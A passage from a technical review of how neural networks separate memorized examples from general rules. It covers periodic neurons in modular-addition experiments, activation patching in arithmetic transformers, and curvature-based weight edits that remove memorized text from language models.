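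This is evidence that the search can find useful places to intervene, but it is not strong evidence about where the network stores the examples. The main tests measured the network's predictions for the chosen examples and whether an attacker could tell from its outputs that it had trained on them. A network could pass both and still retain information that would make the examples unusually easy to relearn.

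## Can memorizing neurons be separated from those that compute the rule?

When a network classifies photographs, nobody knows what its general rule should look like in the weights, so researchers can't easily tell whether a given neuron computes the rule or stores an answer. For arithmetic tasks, however, we know the rule and can sometimes recognize it in the weights. Experimenters can then put wrong answers in the training set and test whether separate neurons memorize them.

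### Why neurons that add are periodic

Most of these experiments use modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (modulo 12, 9 + 5 = 2). *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported delayed generalization on small arithmetic tasks of this kind. With a modulus of *p*, there are *p*² possible pairs of numbers to add. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest.

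Numbers that wrap around behave like angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 and 5 are 270 and 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

A neuron can add angles if its weights follow waves. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron has one weight for every value of the first number *m*, one for every value of the second number *n*, and one for every possible answer *q*. Each neuron squares the sum of its two input weights. Gromov, a member of the team, had already found weights that solve the task exactly in a wide network of this type. Apart from an overall scale, they are

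$$u_m=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k m}{p}+\alpha\Big),\quad v_n=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k n}{p}+\beta\Big),\quad w_q=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k q}{p}+\alpha+\beta\Big)$$

where *k* is the neuron's frequency and the phases *α* and *β* set where its waves start. Squaring *u<sub>m</sub>* + *v<sub>n</sub>* produces the product 2*u<sub>m</sub>v<sub>n</sub>*, which contains a wave in *m* + *n*. Multiplying that wave by *w<sub>q</sub>* gives

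$$\tfrac12\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k(m+n-q)}{p}\Big)$$

plus terms that still depend on the phases. If the phases are random, those terms cancel across many neurons. The remaining term is largest when *q* is the correct answer. A single frequency also gives high scores to some wrong answers, but neurons with different frequencies all agree only on the correct one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, compare this to a majority vote among unreliable neurons.

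Training finds such waves because of a symmetry in the task. Raising one input by 1 shifts every answer by 1, and a wave keeps its shape when shifted. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as a result, the main part of the gradient acts on each frequency almost independently when the weights are small. In the paper's experiments with 10% wrong labels, almost all the growth of the most periodic neurons came from the correctly labelled examples.

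### Sorting neurons by periodicity

Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron was with the *inverse participation ratio* (IPR), which they borrowed from physics. For a weight vector *u* with Fourier transform *ũ*, it is

$$\mathrm{IPR}(u)=\left(\frac{\lVert\tilde u\rVert_4}{\lVert\tilde u\rVert_2}\right)^{4}=\frac{\sum_i|\tilde u_i|^4}{\big(\sum_i|\tilde u_i|^2\big)^2}$$

The Fourier transform expresses the weights as a sum of waves, and |*ũ<sub>i</sub>*|² is the power at frequency *i*. To get the IPR, each frequency's share of the total power is squared, and the squares are added. If one frequency has all the power, the IPR is 1. If the power is spread equally over 97 frequencies, the IPR is 97 × (1/97)², or about 0.01. The standard complex transform splits the power of a real-valued wave equally between two mirror-image frequencies, so a single pure wave has an IPR of 0.5 unless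 the two are combined. A neuron's IPR is the average over its three weight vectors.

In the main experiment, the network had 500 hidden neurons and trained on half of the sums modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels randomized. Without weight decay or dropout, it fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and got nearly all the test sums right. Its neurons fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group.

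Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, in two different orders:

- **Lowest IPR first.** The network stopped giving the wrong labels it had memorized, but its accuracy on test sums and correctly labelled training sums stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off at about 65%, the share of training examples with correct labels.
- **Highest IPR first.** Test accuracy fell, and so did accuracy on the correctly labelled training sums. The network kept reproducing the wrong labels for longer.

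This is much better evidence of separate neurons than the search for neurons behind single mislabelled images. Small margins could explain why wrong labels are easier to disrupt, but not why removing other neurons disrupts the correct answers first. One network, trained with moderate weight decay, had memorized only some of the wrong labels. Removing its periodic neurons made it reproduce more of them, apparently because the output of those neurons had outweighed the memorized answers.

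The two roles were not fully separate. In networks with little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also helped cancel the unwanted terms that the periodic neurons produce. This cancellation affected the loss but had little effect on accuracy.

### Sorting neurons in ReLU networks

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* tests whether the separation holds under heavier noise and with ReLU, a more common activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. The networks again had one hidden layer, of 17 to 4,097 neurons. They trained on half of all sums modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong.

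The IPR works only if the rule is periodic, so the study also introduces a more general importance score, called neuron strength:

$$\mathrm{Str}=\max_q|w_q|\;\phi\big(\max_m|u_m|+\max_n|v_n|\big)$$

Here *φ* is the activation function. The score estimates the most a neuron could contribute to any answer. A neuron whose largest input weights are 2 and 1 and whose largest output weight is 0.5 has a strength of 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5. In networks trained on modular addition, the strongest neurons tended to be the most periodic.

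The selection procedure ranks the neurons by strength and builds two smaller networks:

1. To find the generalizing group, it keeps the top neuron, then the top two, and so on, and chooses the number that gives the highest accuracy on a separate set of correct sums.
2. To find the memorizing group, it starts from the weakest neuron and adds the next weakest until the group reproduces a chosen share of the wrong labels.

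In wide enough networks, the two groups had no neurons in common. The generalizing group alone did better on new sums than the whole network, but with more wrong labels, the group became smaller and its advantage shrank.

Two groups of neurons can each contain traces of both the rule and the wrong labels, even if the groups don't overlap. The study demonstrates this with *frequency filtration*, which keeps every neuron but changes its weights. It finds the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights, then removes all other frequencies from the neuron's three weight vectors. The filtered network reached nearly perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. A network built from the discarded parts mostly reproduced the wrong labels and did poorly on new sums.

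Filtering only the neurons in the generalizing group worked much worse than filtering all neurons, so the neurons outside the group must also have held part of the rule. Suppose each neuron's weights are a wave plus an equally strong irregular part that helps fit the wrong labels. Dropping half the neurons leaves the same mixture in the rest, whereas filtering removes the irregular part from every neuron and keeps the waves.

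Filtration has its own limits. The outputs of the two filtered networks don't add up to the output of the original, because ReLU is not linear. The method also requires knowing that the rule consists of waves. For multiplication, the waves are hidden unless the numbers are reordered, and selecting neurons by IPR brought no noticeable improvement, although selecting them by strength still did.

The result also holds, at least partly, in a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. The network then reproduced 36.8% of the wrong labels, down from 100%, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training sums fell only to 98.1%.

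### Does the filter supply the rule?

A filter that keeps only waves might add the rule to a network that hadn't learned it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) provides a check on this. Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden neurons to add modulo 97, then replaced all their weights with ideal waves, keeping only each neuron's main frequency and phases. The table shows accuracy on sums outside the training set.

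| Wrong training labels | Trained network | Rebuilt from the final weights | Rebuilt from the weights at 99% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, which is chance level, so the frequencies and phases needed for the rule must have come from training. The last column shows that much of this information was already present when the networks had just fitted their training data and their own accuracy on new sums was still close to zero.

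These numbers measure what someone who knows the solution can recover from the weights. With 30% wrong labels, the network itself almost never answered a new sum correctly, so saying that it had learned to add would be misleading. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the rule was still in the weights, but memorizing the wrong labels kept it from showing in the network's answers.

### Wrong answers built on correct ones

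In the language models studied in *Reason to Rote*, the same neurons seem to both memorize answers and compute the rule. The main experiment trained a small four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. In 5% of them, every digit of the answer was wrong.

The model first learned to add. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after about step 5,000.

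After memorizing a wrong answer, the model often still computed the correct one at an intermediate layer. The study applied the model's own output layer to its intermediate states (the *logit lens*). At layer 2, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. By layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

A second task tests whether memorized answers depend on the general computation. The model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require it to work out who the mentor is. Erasing the information about the mentor from the model's internal state made it worse at giving memorized answers, even though it could memorize a wrong answer to the whole question without identifying the mentor. The effect on correct answers to new questions was greater.

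To see how individual neurons had changed, the study compared the final addition model with a copy saved at step 1,000, before it memorized the wrong answers. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this wrong answer normally responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its response to this particular sum fell from 2.07 in the early copy to 0.18 in the final model, while its overall pattern of responses stayed much the same. The study calls such exceptions "outlier heuristics".

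The researchers then used *activation patching*, which replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. They ran the final model on a sum and replaced the activations of one layer's neurons with those from the early copy, leaving the weights unchanged. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced the model's ability to produce memorized answers but barely affected its answers to new sums, and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

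As expected, activations from an earlier model that had not memorized the wrong answers favour the correct ones. The final model's ability to use these activations is more informative, because if memorization had changed what the neurons do, the old activations should have disrupted correct answers as well. However, the patching replaced whole layers, so it doesn't show that every neuron involved in memorization also helps with addition. The evidence for individual neurons comes from a handful of examples.

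Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 to add four numbers, except when the last two were one of ten chosen pairs, in which case the model had to output a fixed random code. They then looked for neurons whose activations differed between when the model gave the code and when it gave the correct sum. Shifting these activations made the model give the correct sum instead of the code in 70.3% of cases for GPT-2 and 92.3% for LLaMA.

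Huang and colleagues describe the neurons as distinct subsets for memorization and generalization. But a neuron that helps with both would also pass their test if its activation differed between the two cases, as it did for the neuron whose response fell from 2.07 to 0.18. The experiment shows that the two behaviours can be distinguished inside the model and that researchers can switch between them, but not that different neurons produce them.

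### When are separate neurons likely?

A network is most likely to use separate neurons for memorizing and for computing the rule when the rule requires a special kind of neuron and the network has others to spare. Modular addition favours neurons that respond in waves, but a list of random wrong answers has no regular frequency, so a neuron specialized for the rule will be poor at memorizing those answers, and vice versa. There is less need for separate neurons in the ordinary addition task in *Reason to Rote*, where each neuron responds to a range of sums and suppressing its response to one sum does little harm to the others.

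The order of learning may also affect how memorization and rule computation are divided among neurons. If a model can already add, training can adjust its existing neurons to produce a wrong answer. In the modular addition experiments, memorization usually came before generalization. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found that the networks initially fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. Wang and colleagues explain this by examples that share both an input number and a label, which reinforce each other early in training. Only random labels can create such pairs, because correct sums with one number in common always have different answers. No study seems to have tested whether changing the order of learning changes this division among neurons.

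This early advantage may not extend beyond arithmetic. The same study also reports it on MNIST, where a network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one epoch. But this result is no evidence of early memorization, because a network that gets 97% of images wrong would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance if those labels were drawn evenly from the nine wrong classes.

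More label noise makes separation harder. As the share of wrong labels rises, fewer neurons are clearly periodic, although Swaroop found that the phases of the remaining periodic neurons still fit the ideal solution almost exactly. The drop in periodic neurons may explain why removing neurons worked so well for Doshi and colleagues, who randomized 35% of the labels, but much less well in networks with up to 80% wrong labels. The two studies also used different activation functions and losses, so noise may not be the only reason.

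Regularization can remove the memorizing neurons. With enough weight decay or dropout, nearly all the neurons in Doshi and colleagues' networks became periodic, and the networks gave correct answers even for mislabelled training sums. Batch normalization had a similar effect on the answers, but it reduced the memorizing neurons' influence on the output instead of removing the neurons.

The right amount of regularization depends on the network. Wang and colleagues trained a network that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, on data with 10% wrong labels. Without weight decay, the network memorized everything and got no test sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0001 it both memorized and generalized, with 0.0005 it ignored the wrong labels, and with 0.001 it didn't learn. Doshi and colleagues' networks generalized without any weight decay.

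Architecture can determine whether memorization is possible. A network that uses the same weights for both inputs must give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so it can't memorize different wrong answers for the two, however many neurons it has.

There are also theoretical reasons not to expect separate neurons in general. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a task in which most labels follow a simple linear rule and the rest are random. The networks are very wide, and their hidden units have fixed random input weights, so only the output weights are trained. The linear part of each hidden unit's activation function helps the network learn the rule, and the nonlinear part adds capacity to store the random labels. With ReLU, such a network can fit the random labels almost perfectly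 and still generalize well, while a purely linear classifier has to trade one off against the other.

Every hidden unit in this model has the same activation function, so every unit contributes to both the rule and the stored answers. The two can be separated mathematically, but not by assigning each unit to one or the other. Frequency filtration similarly separated components that removing neurons could not. Example-tied dropout can force the rule and the stored answers into different units, but nothing in ordinary training generally forces this separation. If language models usually store answers by adjusting neurons they also use to calculate, removing what they have memorized should damage their arithmetic too.

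## Do memorization and generalization use different directions in the weights?

Filtering by frequency separated the rule from the memorized answers in networks that add, but it works only if we know that the rule consists of waves. Curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction, may let us separate the two in networks whose rule is unknown, such as image classifiers and language models. Recent experiments suggest that networks store memorized answers largely in directions where the average loss is nearly flat.

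### Curvature and Fisher information

A network's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A direction in this space is a fixed combination of changes to the weights. By the end of training, the loss has little slope in any direction, so directions differ mainly in how quickly the loss rises on either side. For a small change Δ to the weights *θ*,

$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta$$

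*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. Moving the weights by 0.1 along a sharp direction with a curvature of 100 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5. The same move along a flatter direction with a curvature of 1 raises it by 0.005.

Many studies use the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_c p(c|x_i)\,s_{ic}s_{ic}^{T},\qquad s_{ic}=\nabla_\theta\log p(c|x_i)$$

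Here *p*(*c*|*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability the network gives to class *c* for example *x<sub>i</sub>*. The matrix measures how strongly these probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. It depends on the network's outputs, not on the labels. With the cross-entropy loss, it is usually close to the Hessian when the network fits its labels well.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and, for an input *x*, gives one of two classes the probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*wx*</sup>). Its Fisher information for that input is *p*(1 − *p*)*x*². If *x* = 2, this is 1 when the network gives both classes equal probability (*p* = 0.5), but only about 0.04 when *p* = 0.99, because a very confident output barely changes when *w* changes slightly.

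### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Studies of single examples link memorization to high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to an image's pixels. They made small random changes to each training image, measured how much the gradient of the loss changed, and averaged the result over all training epochs. The images with the highest curvature were mostly mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual.

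These scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores on CIFAR-100, and 0.72 on ImageNet. This is impressive for a method that trains one network instead of thousands, but cosine similarity overstates the match. Two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the images differently. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a similarity of 0.8.

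Label noise provides a clearer test. When 1% of the labels were wrong, curvature distinguished mislabelled from clean images with an AUC of 1.00 on MNIST, 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on CIFAR-100. With 10% wrong labels, the AUC fell to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100.

The curvature of the loss, averaged over the training images, rose until the network began to overfit, then fell. Garg and colleagues attribute the fall to the network's growing confidence about images it has already fitted. Curvature measured at the end of training can therefore understate how sharp the loss was while the network was memorizing.

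In image generators, input curvature is more informative about the whole model than about single images. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the average curvatures for training and held-out images separated as a model began to copy its training data. But once copying was common, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) measured the curvature of a diffusion model's energy, which is low for images to which the model assigns high probability. The energy was generally more sharply curved around copies of training images than around new images.

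In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) explain why it makes sense to look for memorized examples in flat directions, even if those examples are sharp, by distinguishing the loss on one example from the average loss on many.

Suppose a network has 1,000 training examples, and its answer to each one depends on a separate direction in the weights. Each of these directions has a curvature of 100 on its own example and 0 on the other 999, so its average curvature is 100/1,000, or 0.1. Another direction, shared by all the examples, has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average curvature is 1, which is ten times as sharp.

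Moving the weights by 0.2 along one example's own direction raises the loss on that example by 2 but the average loss by only 0.002. The same move along the shared direction raises the loss on every example, and therefore the average, by 0.02.

Averaging dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples. Merullo and colleagues say that these directions largely cancel, which is less accurate because Fisher information is never negative along any direction.

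This reversal depends on how many examples there are and how many share a direction. With 50 examples, each example's own direction would have an average curvature of 2, higher than that of the shared direction. A single direction that 20 of the 1,000 memorized examples depended on would also have higher curvature than the shared one. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) gives a reason to expect mostly separate directions, at least for wrong labels. Random labels make training examples less alike, so their gradients should be less aligned.

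The evidence for the first half of the explanation also has a gap. Merullo and colleagues cite Garg and colleagues for the claim that memorized examples are sharp, but Garg and colleagues measured curvature with respect to the images, not the weights. The two kinds of curvature are related, because each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, but they aren't the same.

### Splitting a weight matrix by curvature

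The exact Fisher matrix is too large to compute for most networks. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Fisher matrix has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two matrices with a million entries each for such a layer.

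Let *a* be the layer's inputs for one example, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight from input *j* to output *i* is *g<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>*. K-FAC treats *a* and *g* as independent, which gives

$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{T}],\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{T}]$$

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of *G* multiplies every entry of *A*. If *u* is an eigenvector of *G* with eigenvalue *λ*, and *v* is an eigenvector of *A* with eigenvalue *μ*, then the matrix *uv*<sup>T</sup> is a direction in the layer's weights with estimated curvature *λμ*.

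This approximation can make a memorized example's direction look much too flat. Suppose one example in 1,000 has an input along *v* and a gradient along *u*, each with a squared size of 10, and the other examples have neither. The curvature for that example is 10 × 10, or 100, so the true average is 0.1. K-FAC averages the two factors separately and gets 0.01 for each, so its estimate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

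Merullo and colleagues then wrote each weight matrix *W* as a sum of components along these directions:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{T},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{T}Wv_j$$

They ranked the components by estimated curvature, kept the top ones until these covered a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if *G* has eigenvalues of 3 and 1 and *A* has eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the four curvatures are their products, 12, 4, 3 and 1. To cover 75% of the total, the edit would keep only the first two components.

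They applied this edit only to the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) in transformers. Transformers consist of blocks that each contain an attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the input, and an MLP, a small fully connected network that processes each part separately.

### Removing wrong labels from an image classifier

The first test used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with one that kept only the largest singular values of the same matrices. The first two columns of numbers are for the training images with randomized labels.

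| Network | Gives the assigned label | Gives the true label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Largest singular values kept | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Sharpest directions kept | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Mislabelled images tend to have small margins, so many kinds of damage would make the network forget their assigned labels. But damage alone would be unlikely to raise accuracy on new images by 4.7 points, so the edit seems to have removed something that was interfering with generalization. It did not undo all the harm from the wrong labels, since the same kind of network reached 77.2% accuracy when trained without them.

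Editing the MLPs in the first and last blocks together worked best, so this result doesn't show that memorization is confined to the late layers. In further tests, stronger weight decay usually made memorized and clean images differ more clearly in how they activated the sharp and flat directions.

### Removing memorized text from a language model

Merullo and colleagues also edited OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They collected passages that the models could continue exactly, each with a 64-token prompt and a 48-token continuation. A token is a word or part of a word. They also collected famous historical quotations whose last eight tokens the models could produce.

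Before the 7-billion-parameter model was edited, activity at the input to one late MLP was 23.1% stronger for memorized text than for ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions. Along the sharpest 10%, it was 26% stronger for ordinary text. These differences are modest, so memorized and ordinary text both use flat and sharp directions.

The table compares the edit with the singular-value method and with BalancedSubnet, which is given a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to remove. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

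| Model and edit | Training passages repeated exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 1B, before editing | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
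| 1B, curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |

The quotations are the better test, because the researchers did not use them to develop any of the edits. BalancedSubnet suppressed the kind of passages it was trained to remove but left most of the quotations intact. On memorized prompts, the edited model often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated.

In the larger model, the curvature edit had only a small advantage over the singular-value edit, which did slightly better on the training passages and on perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest singular values may lie along the directions in which its inputs vary most, which would make the two edits similar, but they did not test this directly. In the smaller model, the curvature edit did clearly better on the quotations.

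Ranking the directions by curvature doesn't require knowing which text the model has memorized, but Merullo and colleagues needed known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. They tried different layers and thresholds on these passages before settling on three late layers. In Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, they say that future work might automate this choice and that the method is not yet mature.

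They don't claim that the edit erases the passages. When they shifted the prompt's position within a passage, the average length of text the edited model repeated exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, so the model still held more of the passages than the original prompts had revealed.

### From logic to recitation

If flat directions held only memorized passages, removing them would leave other abilities intact. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect varied greatly from task to task:

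| Task | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia questions without a text | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Grade-school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Exact repetition of training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |

Across the main benchmarks, the edited model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with a relevant text, 74–86% on recalling facts, and 66–74% on mathematics. It kept only 3–16% of its accuracy on memorized text.

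Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but barely changed for naming a country's largest city. This fits the averaging explanation, because more training examples depend on common facts than on rare ones. The evidence is approximate, though, because Merullo and colleagues ranked the types of fact using a proxy for frequency from a related model with different training data.

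The damage to arithmetic fits the evidence that language models store wrong answers by adjusting neurons they also use to calculate. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly calculated that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

This doesn't prove that the model had memorized its sums. Merullo and colleagues point out that exact calculation might instead depend on precise but narrowly used mechanisms. These could follow a general rule but have low average curvature because they affect few training examples. We can't tell which explanation is right from the edited model's accuracy. BalancedSubnet did much less damage to the word problems, lowering accuracy only to 61.0%, so it is possible to suppress many memorized passages without losing so much arithmetic.

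### Exact Fisher matrices in a small network

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested whether the separation also appears without K-FAC. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. This 20-layer residual network is small enough to compute an exact Fisher matrix for each layer. They kept only the part of a layer's weights along that layer's *k* sharpest directions. Their method still ignores interactions between layers.

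In one experiment, the training set included 500 images of random noise, each with a random label. With the 45 sharpest directions of the first layer, the network's accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but it gave the trained label to fewer than about 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as the number of directions, *k*, increased, so no choice of *k* separated them.

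The first-layer result may reflect the difference between noise and photographs more than memorization. Noise would probably produce different activity in the first layer even if the network had never trained on it. Measuring how new noise images activate the same directions would be a useful control.

A second experiment by Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by giving wrong labels to 10% of a set of ordinary photographs. Keeping only the sharpest first-layer directions again affected mislabelled photographs more than clean ones. The network then assigned some of the mislabelled photographs to their true classes but still gave others their wrong labels.

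In a later convolutional layer, the separation was clear when the researchers computed the Fisher matrix from clean images only, but weaker when they included mislabelled ones. When they combined the Fisher matrices of all the layers, they again found a separation with the clean images, but not with the full data.

A possible reason is that mislabelled images share some directions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are mislabelled and all depend on one direction, which has a curvature of 20 for them and 0 for the clean images. Its average curvature over all the images is 2, higher than that of the shared direction in the earlier example. The direction would look flat if curvature were measured on only the clean images, but that requires knowing which labels are wrong.

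### How many examples use a direction?

To test the averaging explanation more directly, Bernstein and colleagues measured how many examples contribute to the curvature of each direction. If *F<sub>i</sub>* is the Fisher matrix for example *i* alone and *u<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*th eigenvector of the average matrix, the example's contribution is

$$c_i^k=u_k^{T}F_iu_k$$

The *participation ratio* for that direction is

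$$\Psi^k=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i^k\right)^2}{n\sum_i (c_i^k)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of examples. It is 1 if every example contributes equally and 1/*n* if only one contributes. With 1,000 examples, a direction that affects just one of them has a ratio of 0.001.

In the first layer of the network trained on noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Photographs contributed most to the sharp directions and noise images to the flat ones, as the averaging explanation predicts.

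Mislabelled and clean photographs contributed in the same proportion across the whole range from sharp to flat directions, so the wrong labels did not follow this pattern. Keeping only the sharp directions still affected the mislabelled photographs more than the clean ones, but this can't simply be because the mislabelled photographs used the flat directions more.

Small margins might explain it, since removing directions can change the weights a lot, while the Fisher matrix describes only small changes. Bernstein and colleagues note this mismatch but leave it for future work.

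They also computed the Fisher matrix for single images and removed each image's sharpest directions from the weights. Removing nine directions chosen for one noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so the noise images must have shared some of these directions. Accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%.

The mislabelled photographs fit the assumption better. Removing nine directions chosen for one photograph left 99.8% of all the wrong labels intact, and the network then assigned that photograph to its true class more often than to its wrong label.

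### Memorized tasks

Fisher directions can also separate a general method from memorized tasks. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of number pairs. Within each sequence, a fixed set of coefficients *w* determined each output from five input numbers:

$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_5x_5$$

The model had to predict the last output from the earlier pairs. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model infers a rule from its input without changing its weights.

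When the training sequences used only a few different sets of coefficients, the model first improved on new sets but later got worse on them as it memorized the sets used in training. It never received the coefficients directly, so it must have memorized something it had inferred from the examples.

Bernstein and colleagues took a trained model and kept only the sharpest directions in one component at a time. In the MLP of the second of three blocks, this edit improved performance on new sets of coefficients and worsened it on the training sets. It closed about half of the gap between the final model and the best earlier version. In every other component, the edit worsened performance on both the new and the training sets.

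This is good evidence that training had not destroyed the general method, since the edit involved no retraining. But even here the separation appeared in only one component, so flat directions in general can't be equated with memorization.

### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues also built a linear model to show why removing flat directions can improve predictions. Each example has *r* useful features and *d* "barcode" features. The barcode features are random numbers that help identify a training example but contain no information about its correct label.

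The *i*th useful feature is *μ<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*, where *u<sub>i</sub>* is randomly +1 or −1. The *i*th part of the correct label is *a<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*. Each barcode feature is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data, the sign of the *i*th part of the label is wrong with probability *ρ<sub>i</sub>*.

The training label is then a weakened version of the correct label plus noise with mean zero. Summed over the parts of the label, the variance of this noise is

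$$\sigma^2=\sum_{i=1}^{r}4a_i^2\rho_i(1-\rho_i)$$

Least-squares regression on *n* training examples gives one set of coefficients for the useful features, Θ<sub>s</sub>, and one for the barcode, Θ<sub>z</sub>. The useful features fit the weakened correct label exactly, so the barcode can only fit the noise. Let *S*, *Z* and *Ξ* hold the useful features, the barcodes and the noise for all the training examples, with one column per example. If Π removes everything that *S* can fit, the barcode coefficients are

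$$\Theta_z=\Xi\,\Pi Z^{T}(Z\Pi Z^{T})^{-1}$$

A new example has a new barcode, unrelated to its label or to the training data. The barcode coefficients therefore only add error to the prediction. Since the barcode features are independent and have variance 1, the expected extra squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients, 𝔼‖Θ<sub>z</sub>‖². Averaging over the label noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\Theta_z\rVert^2=\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z\Pi Z^{T})^{-1}\big]$$

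Fitting the *r* useful features leaves *n* − *r* independent dimensions of data. A standard result for Gaussian data says that the average of the inverse matrix is the identity matrix divided by *n* − *r* − *d* − 1. Its trace is *d* times that fraction, so deleting the barcode coefficients lowers the expected error on new examples by

$$\Delta R=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

The formula requires *n* − *r* to be greater than *d* + 1. With 1,000 examples, 9 useful features and 90 barcode features, the factor multiplying the noise variance is 90/900, or 0.1. With 495 barcode features, it is 495/495, or 1. If every part of the label is +1 or −1 and has a 10% chance of being wrong, *σ*² is 9 × 0.36, or 3.24. Deleting the barcode then lowers the squared error by about 0.32 with 90 barcode features and 3.24 with 495.

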